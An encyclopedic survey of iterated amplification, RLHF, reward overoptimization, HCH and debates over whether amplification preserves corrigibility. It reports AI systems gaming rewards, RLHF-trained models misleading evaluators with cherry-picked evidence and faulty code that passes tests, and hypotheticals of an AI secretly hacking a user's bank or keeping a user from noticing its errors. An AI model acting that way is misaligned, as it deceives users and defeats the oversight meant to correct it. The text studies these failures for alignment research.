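# Iterated amplification, factored cognition and task decomposition in language models

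## The problem of training AI on tasks people cannot judge

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that people can neither perform nor reliably judge. A person works on a hard task with help from several copies of the current model, the model trains to match the group's results, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The AI researcher Paul Christiano and others developed the idea between 2014 and 2018. It relies on the hypothesis that hard thinking can be broken into many small, mostly independent tasks. The research non-profit Ought has studied this hypothesis under the name factored cognition.

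Language models now do several things that resemble this proposal. They summarize books in pieces, write out their reasoning before they answer, split questions into smaller ones and hand parts of a job to other models. It is less clear how much of this came from the proposal, and how much of the proposal's case for safety carries over. The proposal starts from the question of who or what gives a machine learning system feedback on how well it is doing.

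### Where a training signal comes from

OpenAI's 2018 post announcing the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, defines a training signal as a way to evaluate how well a system is doing in order to help it learn. Examples include a label on a picture and the reward a game-playing program gets for winning. Machine-learning theory mostly takes the signal as given and studies how to learn from it, but in practice someone has to produce it. Sometimes a short program can do this, for example by counting the score in Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For most useful work no such program exists, so a person has to supply the signal, either by doing the task or by judging the machine's attempt.

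When the person does the task, the model can learn by imitation, training to reproduce what the person did in the same situation. Because the target is real human behavior, the result is fairly predictable, but the demonstrations are no better than what the demonstrators can do. People cannot demonstrate some behavior at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of controlling a robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's.

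Their way round this was to rely on the fact that people can often recognize good behavior they could not produce. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. A neural network called a reward model then learned to give each moment of a clip a number, so that the totals for the two clips, R₁ and R₂, predicted the contractors' choices:

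probability that clip 1 wins = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error that strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, then pushed the robot or game player toward high predicted reward, while new comparisons kept correcting the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It took about an hour of human time to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to earlier researchers; their own contribution was to make it work with large neural networks and much more complex behavior.

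For language models, people compare two written answers to the same prompt instead of two clips, and the reward model scores the whole answer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as the main way developers steer their models, and as very effective as long as human evaluators can tell good behavior from bad.

### Two designs for a transit system

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the main technical paper on iterated amplification, gives the example of a city that wants an AI to say which of two designs for its public transit system is better. The developers could train the AI to imitate human judgments of transit plans, but those judgments may be far from the best available. They could instead train it to predict how transit systems actually turn out, but each new data point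 would take ten years to arrive.

RLHF does not solve this problem. A rater who compares two analyses of transit designs, each resting on forecasts of ridership, construction costs and interest rates, can only pick the one that looks sounder. The reward model then learns what makes an analysis look sound to someone who could not check it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call such tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither do them nor take in enough to judge how an AI did them. Their other examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network. Burns and colleagues give the more recent example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its users could not reliably tell whether the code does what they asked or is safe to run.

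Iterated amplification requires less of the person. Someone who cannot compare the two designs directly may still be able to think of useful questions, such as what each design costs, whom it serves badly and what could go wrong, and then weigh the answers.

### What happens to a proxy under pressure

An alternative is to train on a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with what one wants. Proxies work for many purposes, but they fail when a system optimizes them hard, because the system will find ways to score well on the proxy without achieving the real goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Such a robot ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if it is rewarded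 for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. The transit paper describes an AI that maximizes the satisfaction users report and ends up manipulating them into giving high ratings.

A reward model is a proxy too, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how it fails. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human judge and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Then they optimized against the small models and watched the large one's score. It rose at first, and later fell. When the optimization consisted of sampling n answers and keeping the one the small model liked best, the true score followed

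R = d(α − βd)

where d grows with the amount of optimization (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's) and α and β depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the gain is gone, and by the judge's standard the answers are no better than before optimization began, although the proxy score may still look excellent. With reinforcement learning the formula differs somewhat, but the rise and fall are there as well.

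More human comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the divergence that the data can support therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

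In both experiments, the judge is correct by definition. The experiments measure how much a reward model differs from the judge it imitates, and enough data will reduce that difference. In the transit case, the judges' answers also differ from the truth, and no number of comparisons from the same judges will correct that.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied that second gap with paid human evaluators. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its choice, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, which the evaluator had ten minutes to check. After RLHF, evaluators approved the answers to reading questions 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more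 often, while correctness barely changed. With a reward model built for the reading task, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

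The evaluators in this study were weak because they had little time. Other readers, without a time limit, had already determined the right answers, so people were able to judge these tasks. The models were also small, and the programming reward came from two easy tests used in place of a human checker. Still, nobody instructed the models to mislead anyone or designed a reward to encourage it, and a short deadline is a reasonable way to simulate a judge facing a task that is too hard for them.

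Checking answers by program does not solve the problem either. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) deals with science problems graded only on whether the final answer matches, and points out that such grading cannot distinguish a derivation from a lucky search. It is so far a conjecture that training on final answers causes models to guess and verify.

Christiano is still worried about alignment. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he used the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 to warn about the problem and how quickly the time to deal with it is running out. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) introduces an interview from the same month in which he expects better graders and fixes for the tricks models use to score well to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under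 control.

### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, but the term's meaning has changed since they introduced it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for tasks that people can judge correctly, but not often enough for training. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. Its owners could tell whether it had thrown out something of theirs, but they couldn't check after every one of thousands of training runs. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. People may then have no way to reach a correct judgment, however long they take. Iterated amplification aims mainly at this harder problem.

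Iterated amplification is one of several approaches to this problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) lists it with debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, and recursive reward modeling, in which people train AI assistants to help them evaluate other AI systems. All three use AI to extend limited human judgment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that most such methods break a hard task into parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly, when experts will disagree about some parts. It acknowledges that splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

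Methods for supervising such tasks are hard to test, because nobody can judge whether the results are right. Bowman and colleagues use a workaround called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people supervise the model, and the experts only grade the result. In their trial, which used existing answer keys in place of experts, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial had only ten participants, and the researchers excluded the results of two who did better alone than the model did.

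In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write that they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. They also think the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

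### What "precursor" can mean

Christiano set out the main ideas in blog posts in the mid-2010s. Ought's *Factored Cognition* dates the first public presentation of that project to May 2018. The paper with the transit example followed in October, with experiments on five toy problems. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole books by first summarizing their parts. Step-by-step prompting, which gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers, spread in 2022. In 2022 and 2023, researchers also trained models on grades for individual reasoning steps. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of intermediate text, appeared from 2024 on, followed by teams of AI agents that divide up a job.

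Laid out this way, the sequence looks like a line of descent, and people have read it as one. *AGISF Week 4*, a text adapted from a 2023 course on AI safety in Paris, presents book summarization and step-by-step prompting as specific instances of amplification. A student could easily conclude that both grew out of Christiano's proposal. But the course text gives evidence only that they resemble amplification, which is one of three things that "precursor" might mean.

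Evidence that the earlier idea influenced the later practice would come from citations, shared authors and what researchers have said about where they got the idea. Dates alone prove little, since people have always split problems into parts.

One can tell whether the two share a structure by comparing their set-ups, without knowing who had read whom. The relevant points are who splits the task, whether each helper sees only its own piece, and whether the combined answer goes back into training. Two set-ups can match on one of these points and still differ on the others.

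Christiano's safety argument concerns the overseer, the person (alone or with AI helpers) whose judgments define what the model is trained to do. It holds that if the overseer is trustworthy at the start, each round produces a more capable model that is still trustworthy. The argument applies to a later system only if that system meets the argument's conditions, regardless of which earlier methods the system derives from.

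A method can resemble iterated amplification without testing its safety argument. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call their method very similar to expert iteration, the technique behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, in which a slow search through possible moves trains a fast network, which in turn improves the search. But the rules of chess determine who wins, so AlphaZero never needed a trustworthy overseer to define success, and its strength at chess doesn't show whether an overseer would remain trustworthy through repeated rounds of training. A team could also adopt Christiano's method of splitting tasks but leave out the person whose judgment the safety argument depends on.

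## How iterated amplification trains a model

In the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2018, a human expert H works with a model X. When H receives a question, H asks copies of X several smaller questions that would help answer it, then answers the original question. Amplify^H(X) denotes the team made up of H and the copies of X. X is trained to predict the team's answers instead of the answers H would give alone. As X improves, so do the copies that help H, and X then trains on the answers of a stronger team.

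Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, call the two halves of this loop by their usual names, amplification and distillation. In the amplification step, a model solves problems slightly too hard for it by splitting them into problems it can already solve. In the distillation step, the model learns to give those answers in a single call. The word "distillation" does not appear in the 2018 paper, but many people call the whole method iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the narrower term imitative amplification for the version in which the model learns by copying the team. Christiano and colleagues used that version in their experiments.

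According to OpenAI, the method needs a person who can divide a piece of the task into clear smaller components and do very small instances of the task unaided. Someone defending a computer network, for example, could divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and attacks that combine the two, and could tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

The team also has to do better than X alone, though the margin can be small. If ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, so the method may suit tasks whose parts depend on each other, which are hard to divide among a human team.

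### Four processes at once

Training a neural network takes far more examples than a person could produce by hand. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a second model, H', which learns to imitate H's part in the team. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with X's help. For each one, the system stores a transcript with the question, every subquestion, X's reply to each, and H's final answer.
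2. H' trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions, which are what to ask next and what to answer at the end.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. This produces a large supply of questions paired with answers.
4. X trains on those pairs by ordinary supervised learning, so that it gives the answer straight from the question.

H' should need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But H has to keep supplying new transcripts for H' to learn from, because H's reactions depend on X's answers, which change throughout training.

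X begins by answering at random, so its replies to H are usually useless and the team gets right only what H can work out alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then rely on X for them, which lets the team answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those next. OpenAI's announcement describes this as a series of stages, from small subtasks to larger ones. In the actual system the stages overlap because all four processes run throughout.

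Some questions come with more material than a person could read, such as a hundred-page design document. H can split a question about the document without reading all of it, looking up small parts as needed. H' has the same restriction. Only X, the model that learns to answer the question, takes in the whole document.

### A worked example

One of the 2018 tasks concerns permutations. A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 is a rule that sends each number to one of the 64, with no two going to the same place. Writing σ^13(x) means starting at x and applying the rule thirteen times. H can look up a single application, σ(x), and always gets the correct result. For anything longer, H follows a fixed recipe:

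σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Since 13 is 2 × 6 + 1, H first asks X for σ^6(x) and gets a number y. H then asks X for σ^6(y) and gets z. Finally, H looks up σ(z), which is the team's answer. The training example for X consists of the question "what is σ^13(x)?" and that answer, without y or z.

This works only if X can already apply the rule six times. If it can't, y and z are wrong, and the training example probably is too. But σ^6 needs only two uses of σ^3, which H can find with three lookups and no help. X therefore learns the second and third powers first, then the fourth to seventh, then the eighth to fifteenth, and so on up to the 63rd.

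Splitting the question about σ^13 until only lookups remain would take thirteen lookups, the same number as applying the rule thirteen times, so splitting alone saves no work. H saves work because X has already learned the sixth power. With X's help, H needs at most three steps for any power in the task, and after enough examples X can answer the question about σ^13 in one step, without H.

Errors can build up from one level to the next. Suppose X gets sixth powers right 95% of the time. H needs two correct answers in a row, so if the errors are independent, the team will be right on σ^13 only about 90% of the time. X then learns from the team and copies it imperfectly, which can add more errors. Christiano and colleagues found that, during training, the team scored slightly lower at each level than X did on the level below, and X scored lower than the team. In their tasks, the losses were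 small enough for X to keep learning.

### What happens to the decomposition

Once X has learned to answer a question, the method doesn't require it to follow the steps that H used. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as an artifact of training, which the method then discards. X may reach the answer in a completely different way, perhaps by shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. Even during training, nobody runs the full tree, since each example has only one level of splitting.

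If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would do. Christiano calls the idealized form of that team HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". But the finished model does not contain such a team, and it answers without producing subquestions that anyone could inspect. A user could have H work with the final X again and read the questions and replies they exchange. This would reveal one level of reasoning, but X would still produce each reply in a single step that the user cannot follow.

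A model can learn to do only so much in one step. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a model learns to multiply single digits, to multiply by ten, and to split harder products, such as 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 + 8 × 7. Repeated rounds might eventually teach it to compute 384 × 19 directly. But the number of calls in a full tree can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and in general one call cannot do the work of exponentially many. A small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one call even from correct examples, and amplification makes learning harder because the model trains on its own answers.

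An approximation is enough for many purposes. Evans and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's network doesn't play perfect chess but still plays impressively by human standards. They also suggest falling back on the slower team for some questions, which would keep part of the decomposition in use after training.

### Expert iteration and its external reward

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration, the loop of search and network that AlphaZero also uses, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They called the search the "expert" and the network the "apprentice", and tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides.

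In Anthony and colleagues' experiments, the original search used 10,000 simulated games per move. A network trained on its choices won 87 of 162 games against it without doing any search, so distillation lost essentially nothing. When they amplified the network by using it to guide the search, the combination beat the original search in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations without the network won only 56% of games against the original search.

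AlphaZero applies the same idea to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain, its network produces a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of how the game will end. A search uses both to work out better move probabilities, π. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

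(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The second part, π · log p, pulls the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. It is the counterpart of X learning from Amplify^H(X). The first part compares the network's forecast with z, the actual result of the game, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

Iterated amplification has nothing that corresponds to z, because the system has no outside measure of whether the team's answer was good. Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference from expert iteration. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how H splits questions and combines the replies. In their transit example, H has to decide, when combining the replies, how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones and which risks are acceptable. The hope is that X learns these decisions along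 with the facts. This is why the method needs a person. If an objective measure of good transit systems existed, developers could search for the model that scored best on it.

Without an outside measure, though, mistakes are harder to catch. If AlphaZero's search favors bad moves, it will lose games, and those losses will show up in training. But if H consistently gives too little weight to the disruption that construction causes, X will learn to do the same, and no result in training will expose the mistake. X's own mistakes can also end up in its training data, because the team that trains X relies on X for help.

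Christiano compared the two kinds of loop in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an October 2017 post about AlphaZero's predecessor, which played only Go. A commenter later pointed out that a game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the program's predictions tied to actual results. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general. He added that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments, which partly tested whether such a loop would learn anything useful or drift away from the truth.

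### The five experiments

OpenAI chose tasks with known solutions so that it could check the results, but withheld those solutions from training. The researchers used a hard-coded algorithm as H, because using people would have introduced complications, and counted how often the system had to consult the algorithm.

| Task | What X has to answer | How H splits the question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
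| Permutation powering | Where does a number end up after up to 63 applications of a rule? | Ask about half as many applications, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
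| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Ask for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

The shortest-path task shows that H does not always have to make a question smaller. To find the first point on a route, H asks X the same question and takes the reply as one candidate. For a second candidate, H either asks X again or picks a random neighbor of the starting point. H checks that both candidates are neighbors of the starting point, asks X about distances, and keeps the closer one. Early in training, this is little better than guessing, but the chosen candidate is slightly better than X's first attempt, and X can learn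 from that improvement many times over. If a later check shows that X's reply is impossible, H returns a question mark instead of an answer.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers. With both methods, the problems grew from size 8 to size 64 during training. Amplification solved all five tasks and needed at worst modestly more training steps than direct training. This met the researchers' goal of coming close to direct training without using the correct answers.

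Direct training needed tens of millions of labeled examples per task from outside the system, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H. X still trained on an enormous number of examples, but H' and X produced them. Each answer required between 3 and 10 calls to both models, and X trained on each example about ten times before the system dropped it. Producing the examples therefore took roughly as much computation as learning from them, which about doubled the computation per question.

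The savings would probably be smaller on realistic tasks. To imitate H in permutation powering, H' only has to learn a two-line procedure. Christiano and colleagues expect that imitating a person would require many more examples, and perhaps a high-quality language model. They still expect learning to split a task to be easier than learning the task itself, because splitting a task is easier than doing it without X's help.

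### What the algorithm in H's place leaves open

The most important limitation, which Christiano and colleagues put first, is that their experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". For each of the five tasks, the researchers knew in advance a decomposition that would work. Nobody has one for economic policy, and the question behind factored cognition is whether people could find one.

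The researchers list other simplifications. All five tasks have answers that a program can compute, unlike the tasks amplification is meant for. X also learned by copying the team, although for many important applications the researchers expected to learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximize it. Training X that way could matter a good deal for safety, since a learned reward function is a proxy whose flaws X might exploit.

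The training questions were also easy to choose. X has to practice on every kind of subquestion that H might ask, or it won't be able to help when H needs it. In the experiments, the subquestions were of the same few kinds as the original questions, so the training set already included them. A developer training X to help with transit design would have to anticipate questions about interest rates, construction delays and much else. Evans and colleagues note that the 2018 experiments also used a new model for each task, so no model had to learn several ways of splitting questions at once. In mid-2019, they knew of no other paper that had implemented the method.

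The experiments are also a limited test of drift. The system received no grades for its final answers, but H's lookups at the bottom of every tree always returned true facts, and H's recipes for combining them contained no errors. Mistakes could come only from X and H'. The results show that a model can learn from its own assisted answers under those conditions, which was not obvious beforehand. The experiments didn't test how the loop behaves when H is sometimes wrong, as any person would be.

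To study this, one researcher later modified the published code so that the overseer failed some of the time. In small runs on easy tasks, X became more reliable than the team it was learning from. This can happen when the team's mistakes are random, because they differ from one example to the next, and a model that learns the overall pattern will leave many of them out. X would still learn a consistent mistake, since that is part of the pattern. The researcher drew few conclusions from these runs and left the field in 2020, before completing the planned experiments with reinforcement learning.

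## HCH and the argument that amplification preserves alignment

The case for the safety of iterated amplification starts from an idealized version of the method, in which computation is unlimited and training never goes wrong. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, first published in January 2016, Christiano (2018) imagines a person called Hugh with a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he could use the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise definition he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he thought it had plenty of problems.

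One reader asked how such a process could ever finish. If Hugh responds to a hard question by asking the machine, so will the copy, and if every copy passes the question on unchanged, nobody does any work. Another reader answered that Hugh should deal with any question he can manage and split the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might see that he could prove it from three smaller results, and ask for each one. The copy who receives one of those may ask for even smaller results, and so on until someone can write down a proof. Copies in different branches might prove the same result thousands of times without knowing it.

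There is a related problem with the definition itself. Let h(Q) stand for the machine's answer to a question Q. The definition requires that, for every Q,

h(Q) = the answer Hugh gives to Q when he can consult h

A rule h that meets this condition is a fixed point. If Hugh's subquestions always get simpler and the simplest need no help, there is exactly one fixed point, because the answers to the simplest questions determine the answers to the next simplest, and so on. But if Hugh just forwards Q and repeats the reply, any answer to Q meets the condition. A commenter suggested another fixed point, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is not uniquely defined unless every chain of subquestions ends. He wrote that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a training method to find the good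 one by itself.

Nobody can build HCH, so Christiano also defined versions that use a real learning algorithm. In one, a program predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same program. This is close to the method used in the 2018 experiments. In another, which he called max-HCH, a reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the answer that Hugh would rate highest with the system's help. Neither version can be more capable than its learning algorithm. Christiano guessed that max-HCH could be equally capable and that the predicting version could not. He was unsure whether these systems would keep reflecting Hugh's judgment, since a more guarded Hugh makes the system safer but less capable.

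### Weak and strong HCH

In weak HCH, a helper answers one question and the exchange ends. In strong HCH, Hugh can continue the conversation. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains this using pointers, which are references that a worker can pass on without opening them. When Hugh writes to a helper, he gets a reply and a pointer to the helper, which now remembers the exchange. He can use the pointer to ask a follow-up question, or give it to someone else. Pointers can also refer to data, so a worker can read the first few sentences of a book and pass on the rest unread. Most readers took "HCH" to mean the weak version, while Christiano came to use it for the strong one.

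A group that splits questions and uses pointers can carry out any computation that a computer can, because each worker can perform a single step of a program and pass the rest along. This removes a limit on what the group could do in principle, but it also means the group could run a program that none of its members understands.

A commenter asked what HCH could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, and the tree had ten levels. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that, with pointers, it could start without calculus and reach roughly general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

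### The preservation claim

HCH is the limit of amplification when there is no cap on the number of calls to helpers. William Saunders, one of the three researchers behind the 2019 project proposals for iterated distillation and amplification, used this to divide the safety question into whether HCH would be safe and whether a trained model would approximate HCH in a way that is also safe.

Christiano's argument works like a proof by induction. The starting system has some desirable property, each round of amplification and distillation preserves it, and so every later system has it. He first described the property as being benign, which roughly means acting in accordance with people's preferences. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along. A corrigible system helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct any mistakes,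 keeps them informed, and leaves them in control of their resources. Corrigibility requires much less than a full understanding of human values. Christiano thinks that even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they don't want to be lied to, or that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button.

The claim is also narrower than "the AI will be safe". Christiano has said the method is meant to produce AI that never tries to do something catastrophic, but that an AI with good intentions can still make catastrophic mistakes.

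The preservation claim can be laid out as four premises:

1. The overseer is trustworthy on small questions.
2. A group that the overseer coordinates is as trustworthy as its members.
3. Training a model on the group's answers loses nothing essential.
4. Errors do not build up over rounds.

### Is the overseer trustworthy on small questions?

An honest and careful person can still react badly to some inputs, which Christiano calls attacks. An attack might be a threat or a clever argument for sabotaging the group. A model that searches hard for answers people approve of might find one by accident, so attacks needn't come from an outside enemy. A worker who falls for an attack can also pass it on to others.

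Christiano responded by restricting each overseer to inputs from a set small enough to check, which Saunders named low-bandwidth oversight. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would contain no attack that works on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt fairly unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰ inputs, and did not know where in between attacks would start to appear.

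A team could test about as many inputs as the lower number. Someone who thinks up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, so ten people would produce 2 million. Christiano expected people looking for attacks to find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would, which would make the team's year of work equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random trials. Testing 10³⁰ inputs is not feasible, because a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years.

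Saunders calculated how little an overseer could read under these limits. A limit of 10⁸ possible inputs allows any two-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, or about ten words of ordinary English, which is more predictable. At the size Christiano considered unsafe, the overseer could read about seven arbitrary words, or 38 words of ordinary English.

Anything longer has to reach the overseers in pieces, and Christiano called one way of doing this meta-execution. A worker might see only "the sentence with the list of words [x]", where [x] is a pointer, and decide how to handle it without reading the sentence. In Christiano's example, a person malfunctions on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". If different workers deal with the individual words, nobody has to read the phrase. An attacker would then have to get the group to produce the phrase and show it to somebody, which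 is harder, especially if the workers vary their wording at random. The general aim, which Christiano calls security amplification, is to combine individuals into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

This depends on questions becoming simpler as the group splits them, and Christiano sketched a way to measure that. Imagine a harmless process that generates questions at random, and let μ(Q) be the chance that it produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

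k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

so a question that almost never comes up counts as complex. Half the time, the process generates a question, splits it into N subquestions, and outputs one of those at random. Many questions lead to the same subquestion. "When did this happen?" is useful for finding out whether something caused the Great Depression, and also whether something else resulted from the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to the subquestion Q′, then

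μ(Q′) ≥ (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

If none of these makes up more than 1/(2N) of the sum, then Q′ is at least as probable as any of them, and so no more complex. It is strictly simpler if the process has any other way of producing it. With N = 16 subquestions per question, 1/(2N) is 1/32, so a subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about where it came from. Repeated splitting would then bring every input below the complexity of the simplest attack, as long as the questions that can't be split are below it too.

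Christiano was certain this was not the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one. He later said that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, though he still thought the basic approach plausible. One critic objected that restricting what each worker sees does not protect the group as a whole. Because the group can run any program, an attacker could hide a program in the input and have the workers execute it, each handling a harmless fragment.

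The overseer also loses some abilities when its inputs are small. The researcher Wei Dai gave the example of translation, which people learn from whole sentences and can't do well one word at a time. Christiano accepted this loss. He wrote that after enough rounds, the group might not know any French and would have to recommend a dictionary. It could still be useful if it learned to use dictionaries, human experts and other outside sources well.

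Wei Dai then argued that people's knowledge of how to be helpful may be lost in the same way. Someone who receives a request forms a picture of the person making it, interprets the words in that light, and balances what the person asked for against what they would want. People do most of this without being able to explain how. Overseers who see only fragments would take requests too literally and wouldn't realize it. If a user asked such an AI to make money, it might secretly hack into the user's bank without knowing that the user would object.

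Christiano replied that this AI would be incompetent but not incorrigible. It would be incorrigible if it hid the break-in because it expected the user to stop it. He thought that a reasonably competent AI would avoid this mistake, and that a corrigible one would not interfere when people tried to correct it afterward. His reply defends the premise by narrowing it, because an overseer that is trustworthy by this definition can still do serious harm through misunderstanding.

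Saunders thought many readers were picturing a high-bandwidth overseer rather than a low-bandwidth one. A high-bandwidth overseer receives a request in ordinary language, has between 15 minutes and a day to work on it, and mainly needs to be trying to help. Ought's experiments used people in roughly this role. Someone could build a version of this today, and it fits the idea that AI would learn to reason from people, but a single corrupted worker could corrupt the rest. With low-bandwidth oversight, people would first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, which the AI would then learn. Saunders warned against judging the method by how plausible the high-bandwidth version feels and then counting Christiano's optimism as further support, since Christiano was more optimistic about the low-bandwidth version.

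### Is a group as trustworthy as its members?

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubted that the good intentions of individual workers would have any effect on the whole system. His March 2018 criticism appears with Christiano's replies in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*.

Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows only English and sits in a room, following rules for handling pieces of paper. To people outside, the room appears to understand Chinese, although the man doesn't. Searle's argument was about understanding, but Yudkowsky applies it to values. If the man doesn't know what the papers mean, his taste in food can't influence what the room orders from a restaurant. In the same way, good people who each carry out one step of a program they don't understand can't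 make the program good. Yudkowsky calls Christiano's group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and says Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

Yudkowsky also asked how such a group could do difficult work. In his example, each worker lives for one day, starts with only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by the evening. How would they invent Hessian-free optimization, a neural network training technique that requires calculus and has no simple everyday analogy? He suspected they could do it only by blindly running some powerful program, which would make their understanding and values irrelevant.

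Christiano replied that he had never claimed a system must be aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, where optimization means searching for whatever scores best by some standard. The plan is to start with agents that do no dangerous optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could set off a dangerous search by accident, and said this would leave him no closer to a solution. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can split up hard thinking without setting off such a search, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

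He had already given an example of how such an accident might happen, and Saunders later used it too. A worker who wants to know what an AI should do for a user first asks a helper what the user wants, and gets back a description of the user's values, V. The worker then asks another helper which behavior is best according to V. Both questions sound sensible, but the second helper will look for whatever serves V best, and V is bound to be wrong or incomplete somewhere. If the user would step in on noticing the error, keeping the user from noticing may score well on V.

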